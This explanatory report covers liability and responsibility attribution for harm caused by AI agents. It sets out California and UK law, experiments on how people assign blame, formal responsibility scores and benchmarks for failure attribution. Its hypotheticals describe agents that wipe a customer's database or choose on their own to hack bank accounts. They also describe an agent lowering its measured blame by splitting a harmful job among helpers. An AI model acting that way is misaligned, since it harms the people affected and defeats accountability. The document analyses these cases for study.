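Under Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section does not specify who is liable. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* still allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

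Causal scores could therefore be used as evidence in a Californian case. A company could argue that the data would have been lost whatever its agent did, or that a customer's own script was also at fault. Yao's frolic rule would be harder to use, because a user who says that the agent abandoned its task and acted on an aim of its own comes close to making the forbidden argument. The user could reply that the claimant has to prove scope, so denying it is not a defense. A court would have to decide whether that reply succeeds.

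The E-SIGN Act of 2000, a federal law on electronic contracts, also leaves open when an agent's action is attributable to a person. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Act prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The firm suggests that the instructions, permissions and credentials a company gave its agent will matter in practice. A company can write these down in advance, as the auditing system Audita requires with its duty standards, and a program can then check conduct against them. However, the employers in Bushey and Bazley were liable for acts they had never permitted, so a list of permissions would not by itself mark the limits of liability.

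The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on July 7, 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts. It concludes that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

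Vicarious liability is one of the tools that fit AI agents poorly. AI agents are not legal persons, and according to the statement, as an article in Solicitors Journal explains, the traditional doctrine is difficult to apply to them directly. But an employer may be vicariously liable when a human employee causes harm by using AI in the course of employment. If an employee starts a coordinating agent and one of its helpers wipes a customer's database, an English court would therefore ask whether the employee had done something wrong in using the agent and whether the employee was on the company's business at the time, not whether the helper was on a frolic.

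## How people divide responsibility in experiments

Jurors in American negligence trials use their own judgment to decide whether a defendant's carelessness caused the harm, and often what percentage of the fault each party bears. A causal score offered in evidence to replace or guide those judgments should be related to them at least loosely. Psychologists have tested whether such scores are by asking people to rate the responsibility of each member of a team and, more recently, of each member of a chain of command that includes AI systems.

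### Counting triangles

The first test of Chockler and Halpern's score came from Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*. They had 69 people play a game, each in a team with three computer players. Each participant had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram, then saw every team member's error and whether the team had won. The participant then rated how responsible each member was for the result, from 0 to 10. The game lasted ten rounds, under one of three rules:

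- The team lost if its members' errors added up to more than 6.
- The team lost if any member was off by more than 2.
- The team won if at least one member had exactly the right answer.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared three ways to predict the ratings. Under matching, a member's responsibility for a loss equals that member's own error. Under the but-for test, anyone who could have changed the result on their own gets 10 and everyone else gets 0. The third method multiplies Chockler and Halpern's score by 10. The table shows the predictions for a loss under the second rule.

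| Player | Error | Chockler and Halpern | But-for test | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Toby | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Mark | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Kathy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

John and Toby were both off by too much for either to have saved the round alone, so nobody is responsible under the but-for test. Each would have been decisive if the other had done better, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

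Chockler and Halpern's score had a median correlation of 0.61 with participants' ratings, against 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for matching. It was the best predictor for 52 of the 69 participants, and matching was best for the other 17. But the size of an error affected the ratings even when the rule made it irrelevant. Under the second rule, people gave more blame to a player who was off by 4 than to one who was off by 3, although both had missed the limit. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that a weighted version of the score might fit better.

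Every team member in the game had the same job, so people could also have been splitting the blame equally among everyone who failed. Each member's share would then fall as more members failed, just as their degree of responsibility does. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) tested this explanation with a team whose members had different roles. The team won only if C and D both completed their tasks and at least one of A and B did too. In the second experiment, 61 students rated each player's blame for a loss from 0 to 10.

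| Who succeeded | A's degree of responsibility | A's average blame |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 5.75 |
| Only B | 1/4 | 3.69 |
| Only C | 1/2 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 1 | 6.95 |

Three players failed in both the second and third rows, so equal splitting predicts the same blame for A in each. But people blamed A much less when B, who could have stood in for A, had succeeded. This supports the score, although the small rise from 5.75 to 6.00 was not statistically significant. The score does not explain why people blamed C and D more than A and B when all four players failed, since each then had a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

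### Importance before the event

C and D differed from A and B before anyone started playing, because the team could not win without them. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) therefore argue in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* that people consider both pivotality and criticality when they assign responsibility. Pivotality, which Chockler and Halpern's score measures, is how close a person's action came to deciding the outcome once everyone had acted. Criticality, or more plainly "expected importance", is how important the person seemed for the outcome beforehand.

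Bystanders to an attack show why the second factor may be necessary. If any one of ten bystanders could have stopped the attack and none did, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. A lone bystander who did nothing also has a degree of 1, but most people would hold that person more responsible than any of the ten.

Lagnado and colleagues asked 40 people to rate a player's importance to various teams, and then the player's responsibility for particular results, from 0 to 100. A simple rule predicted the importance ratings with a correlation of 0.97. The rule gives a score of 1 to any player whose success is necessary, and divides 1 equally among players who can substitute for each other.

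Both the player's expected importance and the number of changes needed to make the player decisive affected the ratings of responsibility. In one set of cases with the same expected importance, the average rating was 48 when two changes were needed, 58 when one was needed, and 82 or 90 when the player was already decisive. In two other cases the degree of responsibility was 1/2, but the rating was 25 when the player had seemed less important and 66 when the player had seemed more important.

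Expected importance sometimes affected people's judgments more than the degree of responsibility did. When four players all failed at a task, each had a degree of responsibility of 1 if the task needed only one success, but 1/4 if it needed all four. People nevertheless held a player more responsible when all four had to succeed.

Across all the cases, the ratings correlated at 0.77 with the Chockler-Halpern score alone, 0.67 with expected importance alone, and 0.90 with a weighted combination of the two. The researchers fitted the weight to the same ratings, which would improve any combination somewhat. However, combining two measures of pivotality, or two of expected importance, did not get above 0.74, so pivotality and expected importance do seem to explain different parts of the ratings.

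The experiment gives less support to the 1/(k + 1) formula. When Lagnado and colleagues replaced it with the plain but-for test in the combination, the correlation fell only to 0.89, because the two made nearly the same predictions for these cases. The support for counting changes comes mainly from differences between cases in which nobody was decisive, such as the difference between 48 and 58.

Halpern later helped test the score on votes, the kind of example he and Chockler had started from. In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum showed 208 people a selection of 170 committee votes. People rated a committee member as more responsible when the member's vote was closer to being decisive, and when it was unexpected because it went against the member's party or the rest of the committee. In another paper, Langenhoff, Wiegmann, Halpern and colleagues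 combine a person's causal role with what the action reveals about that person's character. The original formula doesn't include surprise or character.

### Chains of people and AI systems

The players in the team games worked independently, and nobody gave orders. Lagnado and colleagues named bosses and employees as a case still to be studied. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) studied a similar relationship by telling 90 people about Adam, who instructs Ben to attack a woman. She dies of her injuries, and Ben says he would not have attacked her without the instruction. Both men's acts are but-for causes of her death, each with a degree of responsibility of 1. Participants nevertheless rated Ben's causal responsibility at 89.9 and Adam's at 75.0. In a further study, participants judged Adam less harshly if he had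 not intended her death, whatever Ben intended.

Carro and Lagnado (2026) put AI systems into such chains in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They recruited nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States for five studies. Each participant read one version of a story in which somebody hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank. Participants rated each agent from 0 to 100 for causation, blame and how far it could have foreseen the loss, and estimated how likely the loss would have been without that agent.

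In the first study, 50 people read that a user had asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided on its own to hack the accounts. They rated the AI at 80 for causation and the user at 42. The second study repeated this version and added two more. In one, the user ordered the AI to hack the bank. In the other, the user mentioned wanting money for a political campaign, and the AI decided to seek money and influence for itself.

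The third study swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. The fourth added the AI's developer, who had either ignored a warning from security tests or failed to test the system properly. The fifth described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the steps and a tool that carried them out. The table gives the average ratings for causation in these four studies.

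| Version of the story | Gave the instruction or prompt | Hacked the accounts | Also involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | User 82 | AI 62 | |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | User 51 | AI 80 | |
| AI chooses both the aim and the hack | User 48 | AI 78 | |
| AI orders the hack | AI 56 | Human 84 | |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | AI 27 | Human 93 | |
| User orders the hack, developer ignored a warning | User 86 | AI 54 | Developer 78 |
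| User asks for money, developer did too little testing | User 38 | AI 73 | Developer 82 |
| User orders the hack, AI in two parts | User 89 | Tool 57 | Language model 52 |
| User asks for money, AI in two parts | User 25 | Tool 78 | Language model 69 |

When the user ordered the hack, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, although the AI was closer to the outcome. By contrast, they had rated Ben higher than Adam. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human accomplice as free to refuse, and an AI as something the user controls. When the AI chose the crime itself, participants rated it higher than the user. Letting it choose the aim as well made no significant difference.

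The first row is hard to explain with any score built only on but-for tests and contingencies. Participants thought the loss was about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, so by their own answers the two were about equally necessary. Yet their ratings of the two differed by 20 points for causation and by about 40 for blame (87 for the user and 47 for the AI).

### Who gets more, the coordinating agent or the helper?

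In the example of the coordinating agent with two helpers that act only when told, Chockler and Halpern's score is 1 for the instruction and 1/2 for each helper's act. Expected importance gives the same numbers, because the data loss requires the instruction but only one helper's act. If the findings from the team games applied here, people would hold the coordinating agent more responsible than either helper.

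Carro and Lagnado's last study suggests the reverse. When the AI system chose the crime, participants rated the tool higher than the language model that had directed it to hack the accounts (78.4 against 68.7), though they thought the loss was about equally likely whichever of the two was removed. When the user ordered the hack, the difference between the two ratings was not statistically significant.

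This is modest evidence about separate agents, since the participants judged two parts of one product in a single story. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) reports that people blamed those who decided on an action for its bad results but did not praise them for its good ones. The experiments did not find this asymmetry for those who only carried out the decision, which suggests that people judged them less in moral terms. A jury might therefore blame the helper more if it had chosen to wipe the database, and the coordinating agent more if the helper had only followed orders.

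In the fifth study, participants gave the user who had asked only for money a causal rating of 51 when the AI was a single system, but 25 when the story divided it into two parts. Separate groups rated the two versions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But if a rule were based on such judgments, a company might reduce its users' responsibility just by describing its product as several agents.

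### Whether a rule for AI should match intuition

These findings support an objection to the whole test. Carro and Lagnado set out to describe how people judge, not how they should judge. A rule for AI systems has to prevent harm and determine who pays when harm occurs, and people's ordinary judgments may be a poor guide to both.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues had 199 American mock jurors each read two of four cases and divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to an AI that had deleted business data, and did not want to blame the company separately because it was not directly involved in the deletion.

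The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors had first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Each of them reassigned the AI's 15% differently.

| What the juror did | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
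| Gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Gave more to the victim and the user, and less to the company | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the AI counted as the company's employee, vicarious liability would require the first result. But in 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, the share of the victim or the user rose. In 27%, it rose more than proportionally. A rule that copied these jurors would often make victims bear part of the loss the AI caused.

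Carro and Lagnado point out that decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense, and a standard that most jurors found absurd would be hard to apply. Experts sometimes reason in ways similar to lay people. Lagnado and colleagues describe a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at them. According to the post-mortem, each of the three wounds could have killed him by itself. This amounts to testing each shot under the contingency that the others were not fired, which would give each marksman a degree of responsibility of 1/3. The inquest still found that the police had fired lawfully, in defence of themselves or others.

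The reply is persuasive for the facts that jurors decide, but less so for the rules that courts then apply to those facts. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. A causal score that matched jurors' judgments, once converted into percentages, might help to estimate the jury's two figures. Adding them would still require a rule that makes employers liable for their employees' fault.

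## Responsibility in teams that act over many steps

The voters, gunmen and hackers in these examples each make one choice, but an AI agent that works for hours makes thousands, many of them in response to other agents' recent actions. To score such an agent, an analyst needs its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation it might meet, including what it would have done if an earlier event had gone differently. The analyst then needs a way to combine the scores of separate actions into one score for the agent.

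### An agent's part in a failed plan

Alechina and colleagues start with a team plan, which lists the tasks, their order and the agent assigned to each. In their example, one contractor must lay cables for traffic signals before another surfaces the road, because the cables cannot be laid afterwards.

The causal model has three main variables for each task: whether the task is possible, whether the assigned agent intends to do it, and whether the agent does it. A task gets done if it is both possible and intended. It is possible if earlier tasks have met its preconditions and nothing has undone them since.

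If the plan fails, Alechina and colleagues count only the agents' intentions as causes. An agent's degree of responsibility is m/k, where m is the number of variables in a cause that the agent controls, and k is the number of variables in that cause plus the number held fixed. Their score for single events also uses k, but not m. If there are several causes, the agent gets the highest ratio.

Suppose the road contractor also has to prepare the site before the cables can go in, but does neither job, so the cable contractor can never start. The scores then depend on what the cable contractor would have done.

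| Would the cable contractor have done the work? | Road contractor | Cable contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2/2 = 1 | 0 |
| No | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The record of the work can't show whether the cable contractor would have stayed away, so Alechina and colleagues use the degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the possibilities. If there was a 30% chance that it would have stayed away, its degree of blame is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. They also suggest presuming that agents meant to do their tasks unless there is explicit evidence otherwise, which reduces the cable contractor's blame to 0. The road contractor would want to rebut that presumption, because its own score falls from 1 to 2/3 if it can show that its colleague was unreliable too, even though its own conduct was the same.

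### Blaming a group, then dividing the blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gives each fisherman who overfishes a blameworthiness near 0. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) solves this by scoring the group first. In its version, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if at least 10 overfish. The group's blameworthiness is how much the fishermen could have lowered the chance of the fish dying out by coordinating, discounted for how hard it would have been to coordinate. If they could easily have agreed on fines, the group is highly blameworthy. If no two of them speak the same language, coordinating is so hard that even the group's score is near 0.

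Friedenberg and Halpern then set three conditions for dividing the group's score among its members:

- The members' scores add up to the group's score.
- Renaming the members changes nothing.
- If a member adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every subgroup in one case as in another, that member's score is at least as high in the first case.

Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets such conditions. A member's Shapley value is the amount that member adds on joining the group, averaged over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

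*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives a small example. Two self-driving cars, A and B, approach a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, A would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.6. The chance of a crash would then have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the lowest they could have achieved. The calculation starts with both cars braking and switches them, one at a time, to what they actually did.

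| Order of switching | Risk added by A | Risk added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 |
| B, then A | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The two averages add up to 0.88, which is the total risk of a crash minus the 0.12 that nobody could have avoided. A is more responsible because its brakes would probably have worked. If A's brakes had been as unreliable as B's, A's score would have been only 0.32, so a manufacturer could lower its car's score by fitting worse brakes, unless the model includes the choice of brakes among the decisions it assesses.

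In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, a seven-member committee needs four votes to pass a bill, but five members vote no and it fails. One of the five thought each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thought that n members could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100n, and that changing her vote would cost a further 2,000. Given these beliefs, the committee's blameworthiness is about 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost 500, the committee's blameworthiness would be the same but hers would be 0.120. If she had thought social pressure would add 3n points instead of 5n, the committee's blameworthiness would fall to 0.317 and hers would rise to 0.079, because more would have depended on her vote.

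Shapley values are shares of a total, so they suit dividing compensation better than Chockler and Halpern's scores do. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to cases in which the damage each wrongdoer does depends on what earlier wrongdoers did, and found that the results fit some existing case law well. But not everyone accepts that a group's responsibility can always be divided. The philosopher Cooper compared it to a good stew, whose flavor comes from the combination and not in fixed amounts from each ingredient.

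Mu and Najib's rule can also divide responsibility for the lost database. If the coordinating agent has two helpers that act only when told, and either can wipe the data alone, its share is 2/3 and each helper's is 1/6. If it instead splits the destructive job into nine steps and gives each to a different helper, so that the loss requires all nine, then all ten agents are equally necessary and each has a share of 1/10. The instruction is a but-for cause in both cases, so its degree of responsibility remains 1. A rule that divides a fixed total therefore lets a coordinating agent reduce its share by splitting a job among more helpers.

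### Should a better policy always mean less blame?

Friedenberg and Halpern allow each agent only one action. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic instead assign blame for whole policies. The total blame to divide is the difference between the expected reward the team could have achieved and the expected reward of its actual policies.

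A further requirement, performance monotonicity, is that an agent should not get more blame for switching to a policy that performs equally well or better while the other agents' policies stay the same. A proof shows that no rule can meet this requirement and also have three properties of the Shapley value: the blame adds up to the team's whole performance gap, agents who contribute equally get equal blame, and an agent gets no blame if changing its policy would not help any subgroup.

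A simple case shows the conflict. Suppose a tank overflows unless agents A and B both open their valves. If neither does, they contribute equally, so each gets half the blame. If only A opens its valve, A gets no blame, because changing its action would not help. But B's valve is shut in both cases, so the tank overflows whatever A does. A's two policies therefore perform equally well, and performance monotonicity requires A to get the same blame in both.

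Here the Shapley value seems right and the extra requirement too strict. The requirement makes more sense when agents adjust their behavior to reduce their blame. In one simulation by Triantafyllou and colleagues, one agent steered across a grid while another could override its moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. The overriding agent chose the best policy according to its model of the steering agent. The blame it received under the Shapley value was not lowest when that model was accurate, so an agent trying to minimize its blame would have had a reason to act on an inaccurate model.

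A simpler rule blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. This rule meets the requirement, but it assigned no blame to anyone in a team of four where at least two agents together had to act differently to improve the outcome. The same problem arose with the fishermen. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise that meets a weaker form of the requirement and leaves some blame unassigned.

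### Replaying a run with one action changed

These methods score agents for their policies or for a single joint decision. To explain one particular run, such as the afternoon on which a database disappeared, an analyst has to trace individual actions. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, provide a way to do this. The process in the title is a standard model of a team that acts over several time steps, in which each agent sees only part of what is going on. They turn it into a structural causal model with four kinds of equation:

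- The state of the world depends on the previous state, the previous actions and chance.
- What an agent observes depends on the state and chance.
- An agent's information depends on its previous information, its own last action, its new observation and chance.
- An agent's action depends on its information and chance.

The chance terms together form the context. The analyst can hold this context fixed, change one action, and replay the run, with each agent responding to the new events according to its policy.

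Working out what would have happened in a run if an agent had acted differently requires more than knowing all the probabilities. Suppose a helper deletes a file half the time, whichever of two instructions it receives. One model might use the same hidden coin toss for both instructions, so a file deleted under one would certainly have been deleted under the other. Another might use a separate toss for each, making the second deletion only 50% likely. Both models fit the data equally well however many runs are observed, but they give different probabilities for what would have happened in a particular run under the other instruction. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose a class of models in which a result can change only if the new action makes some alternative more likely relative to the original result. This assumption is reasonable, but logs cannot confirm it.

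### A bodyguard who could not help

When agents act in sequence, the Halpern-Pearl definition has problems that do not arise in the rock-throwing story. In one of Triantafyllou and colleagues' examples, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. An assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

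All three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition nevertheless count the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death. They allow the analyst to hold fixed what the assassin actually did, which was to poison the wine, and an antidote in the wine would then have worked. The m/k formula gives the bodyguard a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Ranking worlds by how normal they are does not help. This assassin would not normally poison the drink that contains the antidote, but the tests for the bodyguard's choice and the assassin's act both rely on a world in which that happens. If the analyst excludes such worlds, even the assassin's act is no longer a cause.

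Triantafyllou and colleagues instead require that the cause and its contingency, taken together, have no unnecessary members. Changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the analyst may not also change the bodyguard's action. The bodyguard's score becomes 0, and the assassin's is 1.

Someone can be able to prevent an outcome without being at fault for it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a real crash in which a driver braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit him from behind, breaking his neck. The lorry was so heavy that its driver could not have prevented the collision by braking. The driver in front could have avoided it by driving on, but he was trying to obey the law. Under a test based only on who could have prevented the crash, he would be responsible for his own injury.

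### An assassin with a second chance

In another of Triantafyllou and colleagues' examples, an assassin has two opportunities to poison a victim's water. The assassin's policy is to poison the water unless it already contains poison. The first attempt succeeds, so the assassin does nothing at the second opportunity, and the victim dies.

The first poisoning is not a but-for cause by itself, because without it the assassin would have poisoned the water later. Preventing the death also requires stopping the second attempt. The but-for test therefore treats the cause as a combination of poisoning the water the first time and leaving it alone the second time, which oddly implies that the victim died partly because the assassin left the water alone.

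Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by allowing an action to be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the altered scenario. The assassin left the water alone because it already contained poison. In the altered scenario the water contains no poison, so leaving it alone belongs to the contingency, and only the first poisoning is a cause.

The m/k formula still counts both actions in k, so k is 2. The assassin has one action in the cause, so m is 1 and the score is 1/2. An assassin who would have given up after one attempt scores 1. The formula therefore assigns less responsibility to the more determined killer, although both did the same thing.

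The revised formula leaves the agent's own actions in the contingency out of the count. For each combination of a cause and a contingency, it calculates

m / (k − w),

where w is the number of the agent's own actions in the contingency. For the determined assassin this is 1/(2 − 1) = 1. The following scores apply the two formulas to assassins with different numbers of backup attempts.

| Backup attempts the assassin would have made | Original formula | Revised formula |
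|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 1 |

This matters most for an agent that can choose its own backups. Under the original formula, such an agent could cause a harm and keep its score low by preparing additional ways to cause the harm, even if it never used them.

The revised formula removes only the agent's own backups. Suppose the coordinating agent wipes a database, and a helper has a standing policy of wiping it if it is still there. The contingency includes the helper's action, but that action is not the coordinating agent's own, so w is 0 and the coordinating agent scores 1/2.

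The result is different if the coordinating agent set up the helper's policy and the model includes that step. The analyst can then also prevent the loss by changing only the coordinating agent's two actions, setting up the helper and wiping the data. That combination gives a score of 1. The full formula takes a weighted average over all the combinations, so with equal weights the coordinating agent scores 3/4. An investigator whose model starts after the helper was in place would miss this combination.

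Mu and Najib's rule avoids the assassin's problem because it treats each agent's whole policy as one unit, so an agent's backups cannot reduce its share. But it handles the helper badly. The helper never touched the database, yet it gets 1/2, the same as the coordinating agent, because either policy alone would have guaranteed the loss. Under Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition, the helper scores 0 because none of its actions is part of a cause.

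### What averaging does to the scores

Chockler and Halpern's score, and the m/k version for agents, use only the cause that gives an agent the most responsibility. The revised formula averages over several causes, because an agent that could have changed the outcome in many ways had more power over it. Averaging changes the scores even when no agent has a backup. In the original database case, the loss could have been prevented in two minimal ways, by changing the instruction or by changing both helpers' actions. The next table compares three ways to score the agents.

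| Formula | Coordinating agent | Each helper |
|---|---|---|
| Original m/k | 1 | 1/2 |
| Revised, with equal weights | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Suppose a reviewing agent also had to pass the instruction on and could have blocked it. That adds a third way to prevent the loss, and with equal weights the coordinating agent's score falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Under the revised formula, an agent can therefore still reduce its responsibility by adding other agents that fail to stop it, although it can no longer do so with its own backups. An evaluator could choose weights that prevent this. Triantafyllou and colleagues do not specify the weights, but they test four ways of setting them.

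### How much the definition matters in a card game

Triantafyllou and colleagues used a team version of the card game Goofspiel to find out how often these problems arise outside invented stories. Two pairs of players compete, and each player has cards numbered from 1 to N. A shuffled pile contains the same numbers, and its top card is the prize in each round. All four players reveal a card at once, and the pair with the higher total wins points equal to the prize. The pair with more points after N rounds wins.

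Two agents with simple fixed policies played against opponents who chose partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents failed to win and searched each one for combinations of up to four changed moves that would have made the agents win. Even in a five-card game where everyone matched every prize and the result was 0–0, they found 19 combinations of cause, alternative moves and contingency.

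In six-card games, the agents make 12 moves in total. In at least half of these games, the Halpern-Pearl definition wrongly included in causes two or more moves where the agent would have had different information in the altered scenario, and the but-for test wrongly included three or more. Most games had at least 13 Halpern-Pearl causes, and in at least half of the games, four or more of these causes had superfluous members, as in the bodyguard example.

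Correcting these errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in a single game, depending on the formula. These figures add the changes for both agents, so they can exceed 100%. Because they are maximums, they don't show how large the errors usually are. The Chockler-Halpern formula was the most sensitive to moves wrongly included in causes, but removing causes with superfluous members changed its scores in only 1 of the 250 games.

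Responsibility also depended on the choice of weights. In the 0–0 game, it shifted from one agent to the other as the weights were based on more information. This was partly because one agent could have won the game alone by playing any of three other cards in the first round, while its partner had only two such cards.

### Faster searches and missing information

Triantafyllou and colleagues checked every combination of moves, which takes too long for larger games. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) instead use Monte Carlo tree search in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*. This method samples paths through a tree of options and returns more often to branches that have given good results. Along each path, the search selects a time step, an agent and an alternative action, then either stops or adds another change. When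 a set of changes reverses the outcome, the search skips larger sets that contain it, since they would include unnecessary changes.

The researchers tested the method on three card games: Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades. In Euchre with ten cards per player, it found the exact scores in every run within about 420,000 simulated steps, while checking every combination for a single game could take more than 10 billion. Thirteen-card Goofspiel is too large for an exact answer, but 96% of runs at least matched the highest scores the researchers could establish by other means.

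In these tests the program was given the context, including how chance would have affected the opponents' replies to any change. Real investigators usually don't have this information. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic withheld the context, the program sampled ten contexts consistent with the game and averaged the scores. More than 75% of runs then came within 0.25 of the correct scores. That margin is large, because scores range from 0 to 1. More computing power would not always help, because the record of a game may not contain enough information to determine the scores.

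The program also needs every agent's policy, which is harder to provide for agents built on language models than for card players with fixed rules. It uses the original m/k formula, so an agent's own backups still lower its score.

Mu and Najib's method calculates the Shapley value from probabilities, so it does not require the results of chance events in a particular run. They prove that the memory needed for this calculation grows at most polynomially with the model's size. The calculation may still take a long time, because their algorithm goes through every subset of the other agents. With ten agents, that means 512 subsets for each agent, and with thirty, more than 500 million.

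Researchers are also applying Shapley values to the steps within a run. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) takes the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' later actions and divides it among those agents. If the action is an instruction, this method would estimate how much of the instruction's effect came through each helper. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides credit among the individual actions in a run, then uses the results to train the agent.

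Mu and Najib likewise use their scores to guide behavior as well as to assess it. Each agent in their model maximizes its reward minus a multiple of its degree of responsibility for a bad outcome, and they show how to calculate policies such that no agent would gain by changing only its own. The set of agents in their model is fixed, but an agent that could create helpers could also reduce its penalty by splitting a harmful job among them.

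## Auditing failures in teams of AI agents

The card-game programs knew every player's policy and could replay a game as often as necessary. After a real failure, engineers who want to know what to fix often have only a log of messages and tool calls. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a program can read the log of a failed run and name the agent responsible and the step at which that agent made the decisive mistake. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), the benchmark has 184 logs, 126 from teams that an algorithm assembled and 58 from a hand-built team called Magentic-One. Human experts agreed on the correct answers over several rounds.

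### Naming one agent and one step

The benchmark uses a but-for test. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, with all earlier steps unchanged and later steps adjusting to the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the decisive one.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) discusses a log in which a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings share. At step 12 an agent retrieved a table with the right data. At step 16 another agent made the decisive mistake when it misread the table and left out the film in tenth place. The team did not give its wrong answer, five instead of six, until step 19.

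The best methods in 2025 asked a language model to read the log. They named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that newer models do much better without any special method. Other researchers first have the model work out which earlier steps each step relied on. Deng and colleagues' program, DeFA, then traces how suspicious steps affected later ones. BLADE, a program by Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), checks how agents used the information they received.

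| Method | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Algorithm-assembled teams | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Hand-built team | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| BLADE | Algorithm-assembled teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| BLADE | Hand-built team | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| DeFA | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

DeFA's scores seem to be the best on the full set as of October 2026. More methods followed in November, including *RecordRoute* (2026), which learns from labelled failures, and *CoLFA* (2026), which gives the model the correct answer to the team's task. The rows for Claude Opus 5 are less certain than the others because, judging from its percentages, it appears to have been tested on only 63 and 28 logs. The hand-built team's logs are harder partly because they are longer, averaging 29 steps instead of 9.

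Models may also contain more information about a failure than their answers include. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the algorithm-assembled teams' logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. But only the classifier had learned from labelled failures, which may explain some of the gap.

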